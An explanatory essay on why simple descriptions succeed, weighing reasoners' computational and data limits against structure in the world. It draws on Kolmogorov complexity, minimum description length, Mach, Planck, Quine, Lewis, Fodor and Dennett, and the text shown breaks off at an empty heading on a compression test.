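# Whether simple descriptions reflect the limits of reasoners or the structure of the world

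## What counts as a simple description, and what is in dispute

A simple description of a system leaves out most of the detail and still supports useful predictions. Examples include the gas laws, supply and demand curves, and the remark that a friend is shy. Scientists and laypeople often prefer simple descriptions to fuller ones, and philosophers, statisticians, physicists and computer scientists disagree about why. Some trace the preference to the limits of brains and computers, some to regularities in the world that any thinker would do well to use, and some to the fit between the two.

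A litre of air illustrates the disagreement. It contains roughly 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Listing the position and velocity of each takes six numbers per molecule, or about 5 × 10^24 bits in total at 32 bits per number. Recording only the pressure, volume and temperature takes 96 bits. Predicting the gas's behaviour from the full list also takes far more computation. The molecules collide with one another some 10^32 times a second, so a computer that processed 10^18 collisions a second would need about three million years to follow the gas for one second. Using only pressure, volume and temperature, a schoolchild can work out that halving the volume at constant temperature doubles the pressure.

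Brevity cannot fully explain why people use pressure, volume and temperature, because the position of one molecule picked at random also takes 96 bits and is nearly useless. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for an ideal gas near equilibrium, no prediction of the future values of these three variables improves on one made from their present values, even if it uses all the earlier readings. The full list of molecules would in principle also determine the minute fluctuations around those values. This leaves open whether people use the three numbers because nobody can handle the list, or because the gas has a structure that makes three numbers enough for almost any purpose, whoever is asking.

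### Length and running cost

Two quantities help make the question precise. Description length is the number of bits it takes to state a description in a given language. Running time is the number of computing steps it takes to get a prediction from that description.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses three sequences of 10,000 bits to show that any regularity, strict or statistical, makes a shorter description possible. The first sequence is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a program of about forty characters prints it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the sequence will print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and a code that exploits the imbalance compresses it to about 7,200 bits.

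The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, however long that program takes to run. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, through interests in induction, information and randomness respectively (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). The first million digits of π look patternless, but a short program computes them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. No program can find the shortest program for every string, which limits the measure's practical use.

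The length of the shortest program that outputs a string x also seems arbitrary, because it depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If K_A(x) is that length in language A, then for any two general-purpose languages A and B, K_A(x) and K_B(x) differ by at most a constant c that is the same for every x. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives a proof that uses an interpreter, a program written in A that reads and executes programs of B. The interpreter followed by the shortest program for x in B is a program in A that outputs x, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. Exchanging A and B gives the bound in the other direction. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and a few hundred bits are negligible next to the text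 of *War and Peace*, his example.

If c is 300, the theorem permits any ranking of 20-bit strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make any chosen string one of the simplest, by amending an ordinary programming language so that a single very short program runs the long program for that string. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences. Ordinary compression software doesn't help either. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) reports that it gives no usable estimate for strings shorter than about 100 symbols, and names this as one reason psychologists seldom use it. The patterns that people judge in experiments are often shorter than that. Which of them count as simple may then depend on the concepts people bring to the task, which play the role of the programming language.

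Nelson Goodman's "grue" example raises the same difficulty in philosophy. An object is "grue" if it is first observed before some future time t and is green, or is first observed after t and is blue; "bleen" swaps the two colors. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than the rival hypothesis that emeralds first observed before t are green and later ones are blue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* shows that the rival is shorter in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words. The invariance theorem is little help here because both hypotheses are short. John Norton's chapter *Simplicity as a Surrogate* concludes that a rule of preferring briefly described hypotheses can guide people only after they have settled on a way of describing hypotheses.

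Kolmogorov complexity has a further oddity. The law "heads and tails are equally likely" is as simple as laws get, but it does not let anyone reconstruct a particular run of tosses, so the run remains as complex as before. A two-part code deals with this by splitting the description into a model and whatever in the data the model leaves unexplained. The best model H for data D minimises

L(H) + L(D|H), with L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H),

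where L(H) is the number of bits that state the model and P(D|H) is the probability that the model gives to the data. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the first part as the structural part of the data.

For the lopsided sequence, the model "each bit is 1 with probability 0.2" takes perhaps ten bits to state and leaves about 7,200 to spell out. A fair-coin model is slightly shorter but leaves 10,000. A "model" that contains the whole sequence leaves nothing to spell out but is itself 10,000 bits long. The total is smallest for the model that captures only the imbalance. This is how two-part codes guard against overfitting, the fitting of accidental features that makes predictions of new data worse. The total also depends on the code used to describe models, so the choice of language still matters. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this choice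 is wide and proves that there are universal two-part codes, which compress any dataset at least as well as any other two-part code, up to an additive constant. That guarantee is again weak for small datasets.

### Three senses of "simple"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten things scientists mean by simplicity, and these can conflict. Galileo thought circular orbits were simpler than ellipses, while Kepler pointed out that his ellipses required far fewer orbits. Three senses matter most in the dispute over why simple descriptions succeed. A description may be short to state, require little computation, or have few adjustable parameters (numbers that a theory leaves to be set from data).

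The shortest description is not always the fastest to run. Suppose that descriptions A and B yield exactly the same predictions. A takes 100 bits to state and 2^50 steps to run, while B takes 120 bits and 2^20 steps. At a billion steps a second, A needs 13 days and B about a millisecond. A is simpler by Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only length, but a reasoner limited to 2^30 steps has to use B. Leonid Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. This reverses the ranking, with 100 + 50 = 150 for A and 120 + 20 = 140 for B. But the formula always treats one extra bit as equivalent to a doubling of running time, and a given reasoner may face a quite different trade-off. A is the better choice for a reasoner who can run 2^60 steps but has very little storage.

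A Rubik's cube can be solved from any starting position in at most 20 moves, but *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes these shortest solutions as stored in a gigantic lookup table with little underlying structure. The fastest human solvers use methods that need around 50 moves, accepting longer solutions in exchange for a description that fits in a short booklet and that they can learn.

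The number of parameters in a description is a poor guide to its length or the computation it requires. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) shows that the formula sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α), where x = 0, 1, 2 and so on and τ sets the precision, can reproduce any dataset if the single number α is chosen suitably. But to reproduce 1,000 data points at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. The formula therefore doesn't compress the data, and it doesn't help predict the next point.

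Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in complexity. Grünwald reports a comparison of two laws from psychophysics that relate the strength of a stimulus to the strength of the sensation. Stevens's law is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), each with two parameters and added noise. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law can fit more patterns, so it fitted better in 67% of the trials even though the data came from Fechner's law.

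A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts. A network with a billion weights may have a much shorter description than its size suggests. Many networks have enough weights to memorise their training data and still do well on new data, so Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, look for a measure of what the network has retained from the data. They acknowledge an ongoing debate over whether reasoning in the style of Occam's razor applies to such networks at all. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, say that writing out all the weights can greatly overstate the information in them, so they encode the training process instead.

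### Three limits on a reasoner

"Limited reasoners need simple descriptions" covers several claims, because reasoners can be short of different resources. Griffiths distinguishes human limits of time, computation and communication, and treats the shortage of data as a consequence of limited time, because each person learns from less than a million hours of experience. For the present question, the useful division is between limits on computation, on data, and on the capacity to store or communicate.

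A limit on computation restricts a description's running time, so the reasoner with 2^30 steps must choose B over A. A limit on storage or communication restricts its length and can force the opposite choice, since someone who can write down only 110 bits cannot fit B. A reasoner under both limits can use neither and must settle for a cruder description that predicts less.

A shortage of data is a different kind of limit, because more computing power does not remove it. Infinitely many curves pass through five measured points, and even a reasoner with unlimited computing power cannot calculate which of them the sixth point will follow. It might still have reason to favour a simple curve. Grünwald holds that preferring simple models is a good strategy for small samples even when the source of the data is immensely complex, and he insists that this is advice about inference, not a claim that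 the world is simple. If he is right, one argument for preferring simple models depends neither on limited computing power nor on the world being simple.

Machines need not have the same combination of limits as people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Griffiths estimates that a person would need more than 5,000 years of continuous speech to say that much. Engineers can also copy what one machine has learned directly into another, which nobody can do with brains. A machine's preference for simplicity may therefore have a different source from a person's.

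### Convenience and truth

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished descriptive simplicity from inductive simplicity. Descriptive simplicity concerns theories that are logically equivalent. Calculation is easier in the metric system than in yards and inches, but every statement in one has a counterpart in the other, so the choice is a matter of convenience. Inductive simplicity concerns theories that agree on everything observed so far but make different predictions. A physicist who draws a smooth curve through a set of measurements, rather than one that oscillates wildly between them, is predicting future measurements and can be wrong. Reichenbach complained that positivists such as Ernst Mach, who described science as economy of thought, had applied to inductive simplicity an idea that belongs only to descriptive simplicity.

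Descriptions A and B above make the same predictions, so they differ only in descriptive simplicity. But for a reasoner with limited resources, how convenient a description is determines whether the reasoner can derive a prediction from it at all.

Describing a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature instead of by a list of its molecules is coarse-graining, which means treating many detailed states as the same. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because an enormous number of different lists yield the same three values. They also don't compete, since both can be true at once. Much of the argument over simplicity concerns this intermediate case, where a description discards information but remains useful.

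### Three accounts

On the reasoner-side account, people and scientists prefer simple descriptions because their time, memory and processing power are limited. *Less is More* (2025) applies this account to the brain, treating its limits on computing time, power and working memory as a design principle for parsimony. If the account is right, the preference should weaken as the limits relax. People with more time or a faster computer should move towards fuller descriptions and predict better as a result. Reasoners with different limits should settle on different descriptions. An unlimited reasoner, an imagined agent with no limit on computation, would work from the list of molecules and have no use for temperature.

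On the world-side account, simple descriptions succeed because the world has structure that does not depend on who is reasoning about it. Newton held a strong form of this view when he wrote that "Nature is simple". If the account is right, the preference for simple descriptions should survive large increases in computing power, and reasoners built very differently should converge on the same variables. Simple models should also compete with complex ones at predicting new data, even when computation is not a constraint. Where a system lacks such structure, as with a run of coin tosses, simple descriptions should fail for every reasoner.

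On the joint account, both the system and the reasoner's resources determine which descriptions are simple and useful. Shalizi and Moore take this view of the gas. For them, a good set of large-scale variables must be one the observer can measure, and the system's dynamics must let those variables predict their own future. Finzi and colleagues consider limits on computing power instead of limits on measurement. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the rules, but Finzi and colleagues expect a bounded one to learn what kinds of moving objects emerge on the grid and how they behave. On this account, a change in computing budget should change the best description, but only in systems that have some regularity at the new level. Some data should also be structured for one reasoner and noise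 for another. The standard candidate is pseudorandom strings, which a short program produces but which no reasoner with limited computing time can tell from coin tosses.

Some observations that seem decisive fit more than one account. Agreement among people about what is simple fits all three accounts, since people share both a world and a type of brain. A preference for simple models that persists in a very powerful computer fits the world-side account, but a shortage of data might explain it equally well if the computer had only a few hundred data points to learn from.

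## Philosophical arguments for preferring simple theories

### Mach and Planck

The physicist Ernst Mach gave an influential version of the view that simple descriptions reflect the limits of reasoners in *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, a lecture to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna in May 1882. He argued that the human mind has good reason to economise because its powers are limited and it is only a small part of the world it tries to understand. He saw natural laws as abridged descriptions of facts. Someone who knows the acceleration of gravity and Galileo's law of falling bodies can work out any entry in a table of falls without memorising the table. Similarly, no mind could hold every individual case of refraction, but the law of refraction gives the bending of light at every angle from one number for each pair of materials, such as air and glass.

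Mach used "economy" for several kinds of saving. A law gives people less to remember, spares them from repeating other people's experiences, and reduces calculation. Mach traced the beginnings of science to the manual trades, where workers had to pass on what they had learned. He said direct counting could in principle solve any mathematical problem, but some counts that take minutes with modern methods would take a lifetime without them. These savings can conflict. For example, Mach cited tables of logarithms, which spare people calculation by storing the results and so are far longer than the rules that generate them. Mach's economy therefore covers both the length of a description and the amount of calculation needed to use it, and he gave no rule for trading one against the other.

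In *The Science of Mechanics*, first published in 1883, Ernst Mach wrote that science strives for "the completest possible presentment of facts with the least possible expenditure of thought". According to Gori and Guzzardi's *Ernst Mach*, one of his examples is Newton's single law of gravitation, which replaced Kepler's three laws of planetary motion. Mach's two aims conflict, because a more complete account usually takes more thought. He accepted that laws reproduce only those aspects of the facts that matter to people.

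Mach thought that science depends on the world as well as on economy of thought. He told the Academy that efforts to mirror the world in thought would be futile if people found nothing permanent in it, and that science needs a fairly stable environment. Gori and Guzzardi report that he later called it an open question how far nature meets the human need for very simple conceptions. These remarks bring him close to the joint account. People may look for short laws because their minds are limited, but that cannot explain why they find any. The philosopher Paul Carus made a similar objection in 1906. According to *Empiricism or Pragmatism?*, he accepted economy of thought as a reason to bring many empirical laws under a few principles but denied that it produces the lawlike side of nature.

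Max Planck attacked Mach's view in his lecture "The Unity of the Physical World Picture", given at Leiden on 9 December 1908 and reprinted in his *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949). He began by claiming that people who study nature have always hoped to gather its variety into one system, if possible into a single formula. Mach also wanted few laws, so the two men disagreed mainly about what such a system represents. Planck wanted physicists to remove every trace of the individual mind from it. Elek, in *Zur Geschichte der Beziehungen zwischen Physik und Philosophie*, quotes Planck's definition of the real as what stays constant and does not depend on any human or other intellect. A physicist with a very different brain should therefore arrive at the same picture. In 1899 Planck had proposed units of length, mass and time based on constants of nature, and he expected them to keep their meaning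 for all cultures, including non-human ones.

Mach regarded atoms as tools for thinking. Planck replied that the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.6 × 10^-24 grams, is the same kind of knowledge as the mass of the Moon, 7 × 10^25 grams. Nobody can put either on a scale, and astronomers worked out the mass of Neptune before anyone had seen it through a telescope. Planck also argued that the great physicists from Copernicus to Faraday worked from a firm belief in the reality of their picture rather than from economy. He feared that putting economy at the centre of the theory of knowledge would cripple the imagination of such people.

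The historical argument is weak against Mach, since a theory can save thought whatever its discoverer had in mind. The argument about atoms has held up better. From 1908, Jean Perrin's experiments on particles suspended in liquids persuaded most physicists that atoms exist, largely because very different methods gave nearly the same number of molecules in a given amount of matter. If atoms were only a convenient summary of earlier observations, that agreement would be a strange coincidence. But the agreement is evidence for atoms, not for the simplicity of nature, since a gas of 10^22 colliding molecules is more complicated than the continuous fluid it replaced.

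Mach answered in 1910. By Elek's account, he accepted physics that describes and rejected physics that claims to explain. He considered the atomic theory and the kinetic theory of gases fictions, and likened accepting them to accepting a religion. He wrote that physicists may distinguish a thing from the part of it they perceive, but that it makes no sense to conclude that the thing exists independently of anyone who knows it. Many readers have taken such statements to mean that only sensations exist. Charak (2007), in *Between Soul and Precision*, calls Planck's version of this reading a caricature and describes Mach as a "biological empiricist", for whom science is a means of human adaptation. If science is an adaptation, creatures with other needs might describe the same facts differently, but Mach and Planck could not test this because the only physicists they knew of were human.

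### Quine's four causes

In *On simple theories of a complex world* (1963), the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine asks why people consider a simple theory not only more convenient but also more probable. His question concerns what Reichenbach called inductive simplicity.

Quine thought the link between simplicity and probability hard to justify. Simplicity seems to depend on a person's conceptual scheme, as "green" and "grue" show, but the truth of a hypothesis does not, so it is unclear how simplicity could be a sign of truth. He argued that similarity also depends on a person's concepts. Any two things belong together to exactly as many classes as any other two. Among ten objects, for example, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 possible classes. Two apples count as more alike than an apple and a hammer only because people give some classes more weight.

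Quine offered four causes for the belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be confirmed. He mentioned the first, wishful thinking, only in passing. The second is a bias in perception. When the spaces between words on a printed page line up, readers see white streaks running down it, and the streaks they see are always straight or gently curved. A typesetter can make a streak vanish by making it crooked, because nobody notices the crooked path that remains.

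The third cause is a bias in the design of experiments. Suppose a psychologist trains a dog to respond to various stimuli and uses the results to map which stimuli the dog treats as similar. A critic objects that the training may have produced the map, so the psychologist repeats the experiments on a second dog in a different order. If the two maps match, the psychologist has evidence that the pattern was there before the training and that the two dogs are alike. If they differ, the psychologist has no evidence of any pattern. The method can therefore confirm that dogs are uniform but not that each dog has its own pattern.

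The fourth cause is that people count evidence in a way that favors simpler claims. Suppose someone first reports a measurement as 5.21, and more accurate work then gives 5.23. People will say the new figure replaces the old one. If the first report was 5.2, they will say 5.23 confirms it and adds detail. "5.2" covers everything from 5.15 to 5.25, while "5.21" covers only 5.205 to 5.215, so the rounder figure is about ten times as likely to be confirmed. Quine thought people treat theories in the same way. When physicists have to add a parameter to a simple law, they tend to regard the old law as a good first approximation. When they have to change an existing parameter, they are more likely to regard the old law as refuted.

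All four causes lie in the people who judge the hypotheses, but none of them is a shortage of memory or computing time. The first two explain why people would believe the world is simple even if it were not. The other two also make simple hypotheses pass more of the tests that people actually set. Quine thought this partly justified the preference for simple hypotheses, without requiring nature to be simple.

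The fourth cause also has a logical side that does not depend on human psychology. Any value that rounds to 5.21 also rounds to 5.2, so every reasoner, limited or unlimited, should consider 5.2 at least as probable a report as 5.21. But this advantage disappears when two theories are equally precise. A smooth curve and a wavy one each predict a definite value for the next measurement, and a fair judge will allow both the same margin of error. If the smooth curve is still right more often, the way predictions are scored cannot be the reason.

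Quine ended by asking, without answering, whether the third and fourth causes operate widely enough to fully explain the role of simplicity in science. If they do, simple hypotheses should have no advantage once everyone fixes the predictions and margins of error in advance. If an advantage remains, either the world or the scarcity of data must contribute to it.

### Practical tests and background facts

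Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, looked for a practical reason to prefer simple hypotheses. An example from Harman (1988) has four data points, in which the inputs 1, 3, 4 and 9 give the outputs 2, 6, 8 and 18. Almost everyone concludes that F(X) = 2X. But the formula

F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9)

fits the data just as well, because the added term is zero at all four inputs. For X = 2 the first formula predicts 4 and the second −10. Multiplying the added term by any other number gives another rival, so the data leave infinitely many. Harman, Ranney and colleagues asked what makes one such hypothesis simpler than another, and why anyone should take simplicity as a sign of truth.

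Harman's essay "Simplicity as a Pragmatic Criterion for Deciding What Hypotheses to Take Seriously" (1994, reprinted in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, 1999) proposes that the simpler hypothesis is the one people can more easily use to answer the questions that interest them. Simplicity in this sense is closer to the effort of using a hypothesis than to the length of its description. *A Pragmatic Modification of Explicativity for the Acceptance of Hypotheses* (1984) also distinguishes how simple a hypothesis is to use from how simple it is to describe. Because people cannot examine infinitely many hypotheses, they take the easily used ones seriously, ignore most of the rest and use the data to choose among those that remain.

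Ease of use partly answers the problem of language. People who record colours as green and blue have to check the date before they can use a hypothesis about "grue" to predict whether the next emerald will be green. The hypothesis is awkward for them even if someone invents a short word for it. Harman also considered "parasitic" theories, such as the theory that current physics is false but everything observable happens as if it were true. To get a prediction from this theory, a person must first work out what physics predicts and then take a further step. Physics is therefore always easier to use, though no observation could distinguish the two.

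This argument rests on the limits of reasoners, and it does not guarantee that the true hypothesis is among those that people take seriously. If the truth is hard to use, they may never consider it. The argument also offers no guidance for an unlimited reasoner, which could calculate with every formula effortlessly. Such a reasoner might still gain from ranking hypotheses in advance, as the economists Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson have argued.

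John Norton's chapter *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, which also questions description length as a guide, gives a different explanation of why simple curves often work. Norton denies that any general principle of simplicity justifies inferences across all subjects. He argues that when an appeal to simplicity succeeds, it stands in for particular facts that scientists already know about their subject.

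Tides are one of his examples. To predict the height of the sea in a harbour, scientists add together regular waves whose periods come from the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. They do not fit a polynomial in time, such as a + bt + ct², even if it has fewer parameters, because any polynomial that is not constant eventually heads towards infinity, unlike the height of the sea. Waves are the right choice because of what scientists know about the forces that cause tides. Similarly, when astronomers fit a new comet's path, they try a parabola before an ellipse or a hyperbola. The theory of gravitation restricts a body moving under the Sun's pull alone to these curves, and many comets fall in from so far away that their paths are nearly parabolic.

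On Norton's view, simple descriptions reflect facts about the world, but nature as a whole need not be simple. Any reasoner who knows the facts about tides has the same reason to describe them with waves, regardless of computing power. Past success with simple curves does not help a reasoner with a subject it knows nothing about. One objection is that scientists had to learn the background facts somehow, perhaps by trusting simple hypotheses. Norton replies that inferences in different areas support one another and do not rest on a universal rule. Critics can still ask how the first inferences began. Quine's second cause suggests that people may have started with the patterns their senses happened to pick out.

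### Laws of nature as the best summary

Harman and Norton treat simplicity as at most a guide to the truth, but for the American philosopher David Lewis it is part of what makes something a law of nature. He developed this view in *Counterfactuals* (1973), building on an idea of John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, and returned to it in "Humean Supervenience Debugged" (1994). Lewis supposed that the world is fundamentally a vast pattern of particular local facts, and that laws summarise the pattern and add nothing to it.

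His definition compares all the true systems of statements, each organised into axioms and their consequences. A system is strong if it conveys a lot about what happens. One that contains only "everything is identical to itself" is very simple and nearly empty, while a complete chronicle of history is as strong as possible and enormously long. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity and strength, and the laws are the regularities that follow from it. Suppose there is never a sphere of gold a mile wide anywhere in the universe. Adding this fact to the system would lengthen it and convey little, so the fact is an accident. There is also never a sphere of uranium-235 a mile wide, but this is a law, since it follows from nuclear physics, which any good system includes because it covers so much else.

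The choice of language threatens this account too. For any system, someone could invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the system is true and to nothing in other worlds. The single axiom "everything is F" is then very short and as strong as the original system. Lewis dealt with this in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) by requiring that the axioms use only words for "natural" properties, such as mass and charge. He took naturalness to be a feature of the world. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender object in "A Better Best System Account of Lawhood" (2009) that people could never find out whether their words match the natural properties. They propose that each choice of basic vocabulary has its own best system, so that biology and economics can have laws of their own.

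Lewis worried more about where the standards of simplicity, strength and balance come from, since they seem to come from people. If they do, people might be able to change the laws of nature by changing how they think, which would be absurd. He replied that the best system may be so much better than its rivals that it comes out best by any reasonable standard. He conceded that nothing guarantees this, and that if several systems were almost equally good, the laws might depend on psychology.

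Suppose that one candidate system, A, takes 100 bits to state and leaves 10,000 bits of history unspecified, while another, B, takes 600 bits and leaves 9,700. If a bit of system and a bit of unspecified history count equally, as in a two-part code, A wins with the lower total, 10,100 against 10,300. If each bit of unspecified history counts double, B wins with 20,000 against 20,100. The additional regularities in B are laws under the second weighting but accidents under the first. Now add a system C that takes 150 bits and leaves only 2,000. It beats B under any weighting, and it beats A unless a bit of unspecified history counts for less than 1/160 of a bit of system. Lewis hoped that the actual world contains something like C. The striking success of a few equations in physics gives that hope some support, but nobody has made the comparison for the actual world.

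Some of Lewis's successors deliberately build the dependence on people into the account. In "Making Best Systems Best for Us" (2020), Siegfried Jaag and Christian Loew ask why, if laws only summarise what actually happens, physicists want laws that also cover situations that never arise, such as planetary systems that exist nowhere. They answer that laws should organise information in the way most useful to creatures with human cognitive limits. People seldom know exactly what circumstances they will face, so they need laws that work for whatever starting conditions they put in.

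In "Towards a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature" (2019), Chris Dorst similarly proposes that the best system is the one that best helps creatures like us make predictions. The volume *Humean Laws for Human Agents* (2023), edited by Michael Townsen Hicks, Jaag and Loew, collects essays for and against this approach. A system that combined exact, deterministic equations of motion with the complete state of the universe at one moment would imply every event in history. No human could measure that state or carry out the calculation, which helps explain why physicists usually separate laws from starting conditions.

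### Whether other agents would have other laws

If the needs of limited agents help to determine the laws, agents with different needs might have different laws. A difference in computing power alone need not change the laws, because two sets of axioms with the same consequences give the same laws, even if one is easier for a fast computer to use and the other is easier for a person. The laws differ only if the agents draw the line between law and accident in different places. An agent with a much larger memory than a human might find system B worth its extra length.

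On the agent-relative versions, the difference between laws and accidents may exist only for agents with limits. A reasoner who could store and consult the whole history of the world without effort would have no reason to prefer a shorter description. The complete record of that history would be its best system, and the fact about gold spheres would be as much a law as the fact about uranium.

Defenders of these accounts can reply that "law" means what is best for humans, whoever is asking. Lewis once favoured a similar reply, which fixes the standards as the ones people actually have, but he later decided that it was only cosmetic because it hides the dependence on people without removing it. A more promising reply appeals to limits that every agent inside the world shares. None can observe everything or remember the whole world in full detail. If these limits are enough to single out one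 best system, then humans, machines and beings on other planets should agree on the laws. Nobody has yet shown that they are enough, and the answer may well differ between the equations of motion and the laws of a science such as economics.

Unlike Lewis, David Armstrong and Tim Maudlin hold, in different ways, that laws are more than summaries of events. On their views, an agent's memory and computing power can affect which laws the agent discovers, but not what the laws are. Simplicity is then at best evidence about the laws, and Armstrong and Maudlin still need to explain why that evidence should be reliable.

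## Thought experiments about reasoners with unlimited computing power

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature at one instant and every force at work, and that could do any calculation with this knowledge. It would know the past and the future with certainty. Philosophers call it Laplace's demon, and they disagree about whether it would have any use for the concepts of temperature, genes or beliefs.

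The demon could make predictions without simple descriptions such as temperature. It could work out what a thermometer would read from the molecules of a gas alone. On the world-side account, a demon that never thought of temperature would still overlook something about the gas, even though it could predict everything, while on the reasoner-side account it would overlook nothing.

### Biology for limited minds

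In *Limits to Biological Knowledge* (2000), the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg argues that simple descriptions in biology, unlike those in physics, reflect the limits of reasoners. He writes that if people were much smarter, physics and chemistry would stay much as they are, but biology would look very different.

Rosenberg starts from natural selection, which preserves structures that do a useful job, whatever they are made of. Birds, bats and insects all have wings, for example, but the wings have little in common physically. A physical definition of "wing" would have to be a disjunction, a list of every possible structure joined by "or", and it would be far too long for a human mind. Because the structures differ, they behave somewhat differently, so generalisations about wings have exceptions. Rosenberg concludes that biological concepts are useful instruments for creatures with limited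 minds, and that they do not pick out natural kinds in the way that "electron" does.

According to Dupré (1995), in *Review of Rosenberg's "Instrumental Biology or The Disunity of Science"*, Rosenberg makes an exception for a very abstract version of evolutionary theory, which he regards as true in the same sense as the laws of physics. In this version, every organism has a number that gives its fitness in its environment. The number depends on so many genetic and environmental details that people can hardly ever work it out, but the demon could. The demon might therefore keep the concept of fitness while discarding most of the biology in human textbooks.

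Dupré accepts many of Rosenberg's premises but rejects his conclusions. Rosenberg assumes that the laws of physics determine everything that happens inside an organism. Dupré replies that these laws give accurate predictions only in special, carefully controlled circumstances, and that extending them to systems nobody can calculate takes "a vast inductive leap of faith". He treats the failure to reduce biology to physics as evidence against Rosenberg's mechanistic picture. If he is right, a demon that knew only the particles and the laws of physics might be unable to predict what a mouse will do. No known organism has particles that break the laws of physics, though nobody has calculated the behavior of a whole mouse from those laws. Quantum mechanics is a separate difficulty for the demon, because on most readings it gives only the probabilities of events.

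### Why there are special sciences

Twenty years before Rosenberg's book, the philosopher Jerry Fodor started from a similar premise and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) argues against the view that every law of the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology, corresponds to a law of physics.

Suppose economics has a law that situations of type S1 bring about situations of type S2. To reduce it to physics, someone must find physical kinds P1 and P2 for which three laws hold: a situation is S1 exactly when it is P1, a situation is S2 exactly when it is P2, and P1 brings about P2. Fodor's example is Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. The law concerns monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed checks. Fodor accepts that each exchange is a physical event that obeys the laws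 of physics. But a physical description that covered all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", like the physical definition of a wing.

Fodor imagines an "immortal econophysicist" who waits until history is over and then finds a physical description that fits every monetary exchange and nothing else. This would still not reduce economics to physics, because a law must also cover exchanges that could have happened but never did. Fodor also doesn't think that joining laws with "or" produces a new law. For example, sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and friction produces heat, but he denies it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. He concedes that nobody is forced to agree with him about this.

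Fodor argues that special sciences such as economics exist "because of the way the world is put together", and not only because, as a defender of reduction might say, particles are too small to follow and brains are hidden inside skulls. If economists recognised as many kinds of money as there are physical forms of it, they could remove the exceptions to their laws, but they would have no generalisations left to state.

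Rosenberg and Fodor agree that the categories of the special sciences group together physically dissimilar things. They disagree about whether such categories can appear in genuine laws, and Fodor is willing to accept laws that have exceptions. His view leaves a puzzle, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed with the example of jade. "Jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so tests on samples of jadeite are no evidence about nephrite. If money is just as mixed, it is unclear why the behaviour of dollar bills should be any guide to the behaviour of wampum. While defending his view against Kim, Fodor himself asked the question that serves as the title of Loewer (2009), *Why is there anything except physics?*

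In some cases the puzzle has an ordinary answer. Selection eliminates wings that do not support flight, and traders stop accepting tokens that nobody else will take. Wings and money, unlike jadeite and nephrite, are each subject to a process that keeps different materials doing the same job. That process would go on whether or not anyone with a limited mind was watching.

### Dennett's Martians

Daniel Dennett's essay "True Believers" retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in a passage reprinted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. Martians arrive who are as far above humans in intelligence as engineers are above thermostats. They see brokers and bids as clouds of particles, and can calculate the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. They never need to suppose that anyone believes or wants anything. Nozick suggested that beliefs would then not be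 objective, and would exist only for observers who share human intellectual limits.

Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose a broker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The market would have responded in the same way if the broker had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if another broker had placed it. Martians who do not notice this have overlooked a real pattern.

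Dennett adds a prediction contest. A Martian and a human hear Mrs Gardner tell a caller to bring the boss to dinner within the hour and pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the driver will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing about beliefs and desires.

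The story is persuasive partly because its Martians are incurious. With their unlimited computing power, they could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used different words. After enough of these calculations, they would find that nearly all the variations had the same effect, and they would then know the pattern Dennett describes. Dennett's reply gives a good reason to think that beliefs are more than a human convenience, but it doesn't give the Martians a reason to use beliefs in their predictions, since they can already predict everything without them.

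### The compression test

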